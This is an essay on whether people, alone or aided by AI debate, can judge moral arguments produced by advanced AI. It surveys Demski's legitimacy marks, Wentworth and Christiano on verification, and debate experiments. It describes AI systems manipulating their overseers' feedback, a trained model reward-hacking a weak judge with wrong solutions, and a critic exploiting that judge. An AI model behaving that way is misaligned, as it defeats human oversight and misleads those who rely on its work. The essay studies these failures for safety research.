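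Some people have suggested giving the off switch to an extrapolated version of a person, who would understand the outcome better than the person does. *The proposal to add a "Last Judge" to an AI* argues that this can fail even if everything works as designed. Suppose the designers choose a person named Steve but misunderstand what a human mind is, so their procedure produces a being that isn't quite a version of him. This being might see what has gone wrong and still approve the launch, because it feels that something non-human shouldn't overrule people. Steve doesn't understand the problem, so he wouldn't object either.

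Requiring the extrapolated judge to approve of the procedure that produced it can make things worse. If the same false assumption underlies both that procedure and the AI's goal, a judge who noticed it would disapprove of the procedure, so the requirement would favour judges who hadn't noticed it. An ordinary judge doesn't have this particular blind spot, but may not understand enough to see the flaw.

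### Marks of good reasoning

Abram Demski, who works on the theory of AI alignment, proposes evaluating how a machine reached its conclusion instead of relying on whether people approve of it. His essay *Legitimate Deliberation* begins with endorsement, which means being willing to adopt someone else's opinion on learning it. If A is Anna's probability and M is the machine's, Anna endorses the machine's opinion about the ban when

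A(ban is right, given that M(ban is right) = p) = p, for every p.

If she learned that the machine gave "ban" an 80% chance of being right, she would give it 80% too. People don't endorse every opinion this way, even their own. Demski wouldn't trust what he'll believe a year from now about yesterday's lunch, or conclusions he reached while drunk.

Demski doesn't want an AI to maximize endorsement, because the option people would endorse most probably exploits a weakness in how they decide what to trust. Suppose one in 10,000 possible arguments is a trick that persuades everyone. A machine that always picks the most persuasive argument will pick a trick, but one that picks at random from the most persuasive 1% has only a one in a hundred chance of doing so. He suggests at least this kind of restraint, known as quantilizing, since endorsement is only a proxy for what people want.

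He uses "legitimacy" to mean what people should endorse. He gives a long, unfinished list of its marks, and the committee could check some of them much more easily than others. A proof assistant can confirm that an argument is valid, and anyone can count its assumptions. Whether somebody designed the argument to reach a particular conclusion depends on its history, which a certified record might not reveal. It is harder still to show that no equally legitimate argument supports the opposite conclusion, because that is a claim about every possible argument.

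The checkers' judgments must be legitimate too. Demski considers an AI that fully trusts its own future opinions, including those that people will train into it. If it predicts that tomorrow they will want it to have shut down today, it shuts down today. But if it could manipulate them into approving of the manipulation, it would trust that approval too. He therefore wants the AI to disregard feedback that it obtained by manipulating people or taking control of the feedback process. In the octopus case, the committee's acceptance would show little if the machine had won it with a week of misleading briefings.

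With such marks, a judge could accept a shocking verdict that good reasoning supports and reject a welcome one that came from manipulation. But one commenter on the essay pointed out that people have conflicting ideas of legitimacy and could reach different conclusions if each group used its own ideas to resolve the conflict. Demski expects people and AIs to improve their understanding of legitimacy together. He acknowledges that this requires an argument that errors will shrink rather than grow, but he only sketches one.

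His list also includes assumptions that many people agree on, or that have strong consensus in the relevant field. A judge in 1800 who relied on those marks could have used them against an argument for racial equality. Other marks, such as surviving serious attempts at refutation, might have favoured the argument, and the judge would have had to decide which marks to trust.

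## Whether moral arguments are easier to judge than to produce

A committee that looks for marks of good reasoning in a machine's argument has to recognize them itself, with much less work than the machine did to produce it. The conjecture that P ≠ NP doesn't show that a committee can do this. How well people judge moral arguments is partly an empirical question, and researchers have begun to test parts of it.

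### Hidden flaws

In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano*, the alignment researcher John Wentworth (2024) traces most of his disagreements with Paul Christiano to Christiano's belief, as he understands it, that checking a solution is generally easy, or at least easier than producing one. If that is true, people can give hard work to an AI and check the result. The AI can also pass smaller parts of the problem to assistants of its own, which can do the same until every part is trivial.

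Wentworth thinks this is wrong about most of the things in his house. If he picked one at random, such as the refrigerator or a water bottle, and researched it thoroughly, he would expect to find a flaw he had never noticed. Manufacturers have little reason to fix flaws that don't affect what people buy. He and Christiano once argued at length about single-hose portable air conditioners, which blow room air outdoors and so draw warm air in from outside. The owner feels the cold air and may never learn how much of the cooling the warm air cancels. Wentworth puts the chance that Christiano is basically right at about zero.

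Some commenters thought the two men might be comparing different things. A customer buying a refrigerator only needs to choose reasonably well in the hour she has. One commenter argued that civilization depends on people using things they could never have made. On this reading, Christiano's claim is that checking something usually takes less work than producing something equally complex, which can be true even if the customer misses some flaws.

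Checking can also be harder than producing. A programmer can write her own code using only methods she understands, but code she checks for someone else may use methods she doesn't. Similarly, a committee member might write a sound two-page case against octopus farming from principles she knows well, yet be unable to tell whether a machine's forty-page case from an unfamiliar theory is sound. If she knows she is lost, she can reject it or ask for an explanation, so the danger lies in cases where she feels sure of her judgment but has overlooked something.

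Suppose a customer wants to know which refrigerator is best according to her own long-term values. One participant in the discussion said he had no idea how to write down a test for this, even with a perfect simulation of himself, because neither what he says he values nor what he chooses is the same as what he values in the long term. If an AI gave him a formal proof that one refrigerator was best, he couldn't tell whether the proof's assumptions about his values were correct.

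Another participant replied that a complexity theorist wouldn't count this as a problem at all, let alone a hard one. Nobody can describe a calculation that would pick the refrigerator, whereas the method for counting the solutions of a large logical formula is easy to describe, even though it takes far too long to carry out. If moral questions are like the refrigerator choice, faster methods of checking won't help until people agree on what to check.

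### Grading philosophy

In a 2026 interview with Forethought, a research organization, Wei Dai discussed whether the leading AIs' philosophical competence will inevitably lag behind their skill in coding, mathematics and science. One reason to expect a lag is that computers can automatically grade millions of programs and proofs during training, but not moral conclusions. If philosophical debate never ends, as Dai suggested in *Some Thoughts on Metaphilosophy*, even a careful human's grade may later turn out to be wrong.

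Joe Carlsmith, in *Building AIs that do human-like philosophy* (2026), describes philosophy partly as a way of extending concepts to unfamiliar cases. People have a fairly settled idea of what it means to manipulate a friend, but not of what it means for an AI to manipulate someone when it can predict her reaction to every possible wording. An AI that wants to avoid manipulation has to decide how the concept applies there.

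Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but was writing for himself, thinks there may be no objectively right way to decide moral questions such as whether we may use pigs in medical experiments. The answer could depend on how we extend our present moral practices, and we may care that an AI extends them in our way even if other ways are no less correct. He wants AIs to do "human-like" philosophy, meaning the kind people would endorse on reflection. He expects sufficiently advanced AIs to be capable of it and worries more about whether they will be disposed to do it. Training that disposition is easier if somebody can grade the results.

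Answers in ethics are unusually hard to grade, even compared with answers in other subjects where experiments are difficult. Researchers can grade a forecaster on questions about next month, or try out a kind of safety argument on systems where a failure would do little harm, but Carlsmith sees no comparable test for ethics.

He still wants to use the gap between producing reasoning and evaluating it. The best human philosophers could grade reasoning they couldn't have produced, and methods such as debate might then extend what they can grade. He would also inspect how the AIs reason, and let them reflect on and revise their ethical views in a safely contained setting.

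He doesn't think people need to solve all of philosophy first. They don't need subtle ethics to see that an AI shouldn't kill everyone or lie about its motives, and they can often correct a philosophical mistake later. He is more worried about manipulation, because AIs will be able to manipulate people while helping with this research. An AI can't always find out whether something is manipulative by asking the person affected. If she would answer "that's fine" to one wording of the question and "that's manipulative" to another, the AI has to choose a wording before it can ask her.

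In *Can AI do philosophy?*, the philosophy blogger Bentham's Bulldog relies more heavily on the gap between judging and producing arguments. He argues that it is easier to recognize Derek Parfit's work as very good philosophy than to match it, so human philosophers could grade AIs until some were slightly better philosophers than they are. Those AIs could then grade the next generation, and so on. The graders would assess skill in reasoning, not agreement with their own conclusions. Fin Moorhouse, who discussed the idea with him on Forethought's podcast, doubted that such repeated self-evaluation works as well as it needs to.

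Graders who recognize good philosophy may still not recognize a right conclusion. Robert Nozick wrote that moral and political philosophy had seen nothing like Rawls's *A Theory of Justice* since John Stuart Mill, if then, yet he rejected its central claims about the distribution of wealth. A grader who judges skill would pass both Rawls and Nozick, even though their conclusions conflict. Bentham's Bulldog accepts that an ideal Kantian might be neither better nor worse than an ideal utilitarian, in which case step-by-step improvement could lead to several different moral views.

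Selecting the best-graded work also selects for the graders' mistakes. Suppose an argument's grade is the sum of its real quality and its superficial appeal, which are independent and normally distributed with the same variance. On average, half of the top argument's lead over the average argument comes from superficial appeal. If the AI that wrote it becomes the next grader, it may favor the same kind of appeal and pass that bias on to the AIs it grades.

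He finds a plan by Carl Shulman more promising. Developers would train AIs that reason in different ways, for example by giving more or less weight to intuitions, and find out which do best on questions with checkable answers. They would then ask those AIs about ethics. Nobody would have to grade moral philosophy, but the plan assumes that the ways of reasoning that work in physics and forecasting also work in ethics. As he says, ethics might require the right starting intuitions, and success in physics wouldn't show whether an AI had them.

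### Debates with a known answer

Researchers can measure how often debate leads a judge to the truth only by using questions whose answers they already know. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) used reading-comprehension questions about science-fiction stories. Nineteen people, twelve of them from New York University's debate team, served as debaters and judges. Two debaters who had read the story defended different answers, and the judge saw only their arguments and short quotations from the story. Judges were right 84% of the time, compared with 74% when they talked to a single expert who had to defend the wrong answer half the time.

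In 46% of the judges' mistakes after a debate, the honest debater had missed an important argument or piece of evidence, so judges might make fewer mistakes with more skilled debaters. But with GPT-4 as the debater, debate was no better than a single adviser. The judges also knew that every highlighted quotation was genuine. In a debate about octopus farming, Alice can quote a study of octopus nerves, but no quotation can settle how much an octopus's distress matters.

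Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, let the judge see the whole problem. One AI, the solver, answered a programming problem or a visual puzzle, a critic said whether the solution was right and why, and a weaker AI gave the verdict. Automatic tests or hidden solutions showed whether the verdict was correct. Hearing from both the solver and the critic, rather than the solver alone, raised the judge's score by 7 to 16 points for three of the five pairs of models, mostly because the judge accepted fewer wrong solutions. It made no measurable difference for the other two.

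The critic helped when it was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones and the judge checked its objections instead of just summarizing them. On programming problems, a critic could name an input that made the program fail, and the judge could then work through that input. Suppose Bob objects that captivity distresses octopuses and that this matters more than jobs. The judge can check the claim about distress in a similar way, but she can only weigh for herself whether the distress matters more.

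Adding rebuttals after the first critique made no measurable difference either. We'd expect this where a single counterexample is decisive, so it doesn't show that one round is enough for questions where every objection may have a reply. Elasky and colleagues consider five pairs of models a small sample, and they call the idea that their result extends to "fuzzier domains" a "hypothesis warranting further work, not a finding from our experiments".

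A judge that does well in a single test may do worse when an AI trains against it. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, trained an AI on competition-style mathematics problems, using rewards from a weaker AI judge that stayed fixed. Without a critic, the rewards kept rising while the share of right answers began to fall, because the AI was learning to write wrong solutions that the judge accepted. The researchers then also rewarded the same AI for acting as a critic and persuading the judge that the solution was wrong. With the critic, accuracy peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without it, and mostly stayed there. Training on the true answers reached 77.3%, so adding the critic closed about 45% of the gap.

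The critic learned to exploit the judge too. In early trials its critiques grew longer until it won on almost every problem. Limiting critiques to 150 words stopped this but also prevented some useful explanations. Kenton and colleagues think debate training probably leads players to exploit the judge unless something restrains them.

They list "navigating subjective value judgments and tradeoffs" among the tasks without known answers that most need this kind of oversight. They found their remedy more easily because they had the answers. If a critic defeated nearly every argument about octopus farming, researchers would struggle to tell whether it was exploiting the judge or nearly all the arguments were bad.

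*AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026) tested how rhetorical tricks affect human judges. Each of 369 people read one debate between AIs about who was guilty in a detective story with a known culprit. In most of the debates, an AI had rewritten one side's speeches to exploit a bias by making them longer, adding jargon, using logical fallacies, or creating an early impression for the judge to hold on to. On average, this raised that side's share of the votes by 8.6 percentage points, so a side's share differed by about 17 points depending on whether its own speeches or its opponent's were rewritten. The four kinds of trick had similar estimated effects, but the sample was too small to establish any one of them.

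The judges were right 63% of the time when the side accusing the culprit spoke first and 41% of the time when it spoke second, which averages to little better than chance. Judges whose written explanations focused on physical evidence were right 77% of the time. Moral arguments have no physical evidence of this kind, though a judge could perhaps learn to concentrate on the steps she can check.

The result is less damaging to debate than it looks. Liu and colleagues used only rewritten debates that had swayed at least one of six AI judges, so the fallacies were stronger than average. They also left the other side's speeches unchanged, so nobody in the debate answered the new fallacies. A trained Bob would point them out, and that might help a lot, since only 30% of the judges worked out which side had used a fallacy, and those who did voted for that side 48% of the time, compared with 63%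 for the others. The study doesn't cover value judgements, and Liu and colleagues note that the effects may differ in other subjects, such as science.

### Debates about contested questions

In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) chose questions on which people have strong opinions. They recruited 68 judges, half with mainstream views about COVID-19 and half with sceptical ones, and used 121 claims about the disease, such as the claim that homemade cloth masks block bacteria and viruses less well than surgical masks. Judges gave an initial answer, heard three rounds of argument from GPT-4o, and answered again.

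The judges' accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% after debates between two AIs. It went from 61.4% to 60.0% after conversations with a single AI, which had to defend the wrong answer about half the time. The advantage of debate was about 15 points for judges with mainstream views and about 5 points for sceptical judges, though the 5-point advantage could be due to chance. A single AI did most harm to judges who had started out right. When it argued for the wrong answer, they kept or returned to the right one only 49% of the time.

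The right answers came from experts who had checked each claim against scientific journal articles. The claims were contested but factual, so the researchers could treat a judge's prior beliefs as a possible source of error. Treating them that way is harder to justify in a moral debate. If Street is right that a person's reasons depend on her other values, a judge who gives up her initial view of octopuses may have moved away from the answer that is right for her, even if she now agrees with the experts.

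In 2025, Pratik Sachdeva and Tom van Nuenen had AI models discuss who was to blame in 1,000 everyday conflicts that people had described on Reddit. No judge picked a winner. The researchers studied how often the models changed their verdicts and which values they appealed to, but not whether the verdicts were right. When the models answered in parallel, GPT-4.1 revised at most about 3% of its verdicts, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash revised between 28% and 41%. A model may change its verdict because another model gave a better argument, or because it tends to agree with whatever it is told. Researchers would need some standard for judging the arguments themselves to tell which.

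### People as judges of arguments

There is direct evidence that people judge arguments better than they produce them, at least in logic. In 2016, Emmanuel Trouche and colleagues had people solve reasoning problems and write down their arguments. Later the participants evaluated what they thought were other people's arguments, but one was their own. More than half of those who didn't notice rejected their own argument, and they rejected it more often when it was wrong.

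People check arguments much less carefully when they already believe the conclusion. A 1983 study by Jonathan Evans, Julie Barston and Paul Pollard included this invalid argument: no addictive things are inexpensive; some cigarettes are inexpensive; therefore, some addictive things are not cigarettes. The conclusion is obviously true but doesn't follow from the premises. The table shows how often people accepted each kind of argument as valid.

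| | Believable conclusion | Unbelievable conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Valid argument | 89% | 56% |
| Invalid argument | 71% | 10% |

People accepted valid arguments 46 percentage points more often than invalid ones when the conclusion was unbelievable, but only 18 points more often when it was believable. A committee member who already wants to ban octopus farming may therefore be a poor judge of arguments for a ban, and a member who likes eating octopus may be a much better one. This is a reason to have an opponent of the conclusion, human or AI, take part in the discussion.

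In 2012, Eric Schwitzgebel and Fiery Cushman found that the order in which moral cases were presented influenced professional philosophers' judgements about as much as everyone else's. They presented pairs of cases in different orders to several hundred philosophers and to other academics and non-academics. In one pair, a person can save five people from a runaway trolley either by diverting it towards one person or by pushing somebody in front of it. The order also influenced which general moral principles the philosophers endorsed afterwards.

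In a second study, in 2015, they made some participants wait and encouraged them to think about different versions of the case. This didn't reduce the effects of order or wording. The effects were also no smaller among philosophers who said they already had a stable opinion on the issue or were experts on it.

These results matter for formal proofs because a committee might accept or reject a proof's moral premises depending on which examples it saw first. But the philosophers were judging cases and principles, not looking for mistakes in arguments. Someone whose judgments about trolley cases change with the order of the cases may still reliably notice when a word changes meaning halfway through a proof.

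Order effects also let us estimate the minimum share of moral judgments that are wrong, even if there is no single moral truth for everybody. Suppose 70% of people call an act permissible when they see the cases in one order, and 50% do in the other. Then at least 20% of people would change their answer if the order changed. If the order gives them no good reason to change their minds, one of their two answers must be wrong by their own values. So at least 10% of all answers across the two orders are wrong by the standards of the people who gave them.

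Dai doubted that anyone could verify the error rate of human judgement. This method gives only a lower limit, and the true rate may be far higher. By the same reasoning, the 17-point shift in the detective debates would imply that at least 8.6% of the verdicts were wrong, but nearly half actually were.

### Grading how language models reason about dilemmas

In 2025, Yu Ying Chiu and colleagues published MoReBench, a test of moral reasoning with 1,000 scenarios. They chose moral dilemmas partly because more than one conclusion can be defensible, so they grade the reasoning rather than the final answer. Experts wrote over 23,000 criteria for what a response should include or avoid. In a medical case, for example, a response might have to consider whether the patient has consented.

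Checking whether a response meets such a criterion is fairly easy, because the experts already did the hard part of deciding what mattered in each case. A response gets no credit for raising an important consideration that none of them thought of, so the test is least useful for an AI that reasons better than the experts.

Chiu and colleagues also found that models' results on mathematics, coding and science tests didn't predict how well they did on the Chiu test. This is some evidence against Shulman's plan, which depends on good reasoning carrying over from checkable subjects to ethics. It isn't conclusive, because scores on the Chiu test measure agreement with the experts' criteria.

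Danica Dillion and colleagues reported in 2025 that Americans rated GPT-4o's ethical advice as slightly more moral, trustworthy, thoughtful and correct than advice from *The Ethicist*, a column in *The New York Times* by the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah. Because people may rate advice more highly when it is more pleasing to read, these ratings don't establish that GPT-4o's advice was better.

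### An experiment with planted flaws

Researchers could measure the gap between judging and producing moral arguments by planting flaws that don't depend on any particular view of ethics. For example, the earlier two-premise argument for a ban has the premise that the law ought to ban "any practice that causes" severe suffering for a minor benefit. If they change these words to "only practices that cause", the conclusion no longer follows. Or, in an argument about feed, they could write that an octopus needs 300 grams of food per kilogram of growth when the source everyone has been given lists three kilograms.

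The experiment would need about a hundred arguments, half for conclusions that the participants accept and half for conclusions they reject, because of the results on believable conclusions. Each would exist in a flawed version and an unflawed one. It would also need matching arguments about facts, such as the effect of a ban on fishing, with the same kinds of flaw. Participants would do two tasks with the same time limit:

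- Judging: they read an argument, say whether it has a flaw that defeats it, and point to the flaw.
- Producing: they receive a list of permitted premises and sources, and write an argument of the same length for a given conclusion.

A proof assistant could check the logic of arguments people write, and a clerk could check the facts against the sources. The gap would be how much longer people take to write a flawless argument than to judge one reliably. Comparing this gap for moral and factual arguments would show whether moral content itself makes flaws harder to spot.

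The researchers should count false alarms as well as flaws found, because a participant who calls every argument flawed will find all the flaws without being able to tell good arguments from bad ones. The researchers would also need many more participants than the detective study had. To have an 80% chance of detecting a drop in accuracy from 70% to 60%, they need about 350 independent judgements in each condition. To have the same chance of detecting a difference of 10 percentage points between two gaps, they need about 700 in each of four conditions.

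The experiment would also test debate. One group of judges would work alone, a second would hear an AI defend the argument, and a third would also hear an AI attack it. Unlike in the detective study, the attacker would see the flawed version and could reply to it. In half the debates, the researchers would tell the attacker where the flaw is. If judges did well only in that half, the hard part would be finding flaws, as with obfuscated arguments. If they did badly in both halves, the hard part would be recognizing a flaw after someone points it out.

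Real arguments also have flaws that nobody planted. Error seeding, a method from software engineering, can estimate how many of them judges have missed. If judges find 80 of 100 planted flaws and also find 12 natural ones, they have probably found about 80% of the natural flaws too, which suggests that there were 15 and three are left. The estimate is too low if natural flaws are harder to find than planted ones. In philosophy they probably are, because researchers can only plant the kinds of mistake they already understand.

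The experiment would not test whether judges can recognize a false moral premise or a consideration that is given too much weight or left out. To test this, researchers could present pairs of arguments with contradictory conclusions, a week apart. At most one argument in each pair can be sound, meaning that its premises are true and its logic is valid, so if 30% of judges call both sound, at least 15% of all the judgements are mistaken. The researchers still wouldn't know which argument in each pair was flawed, so a judge who consistently accepted the wrong one would score the same as a judge who consistently accepted the right one.
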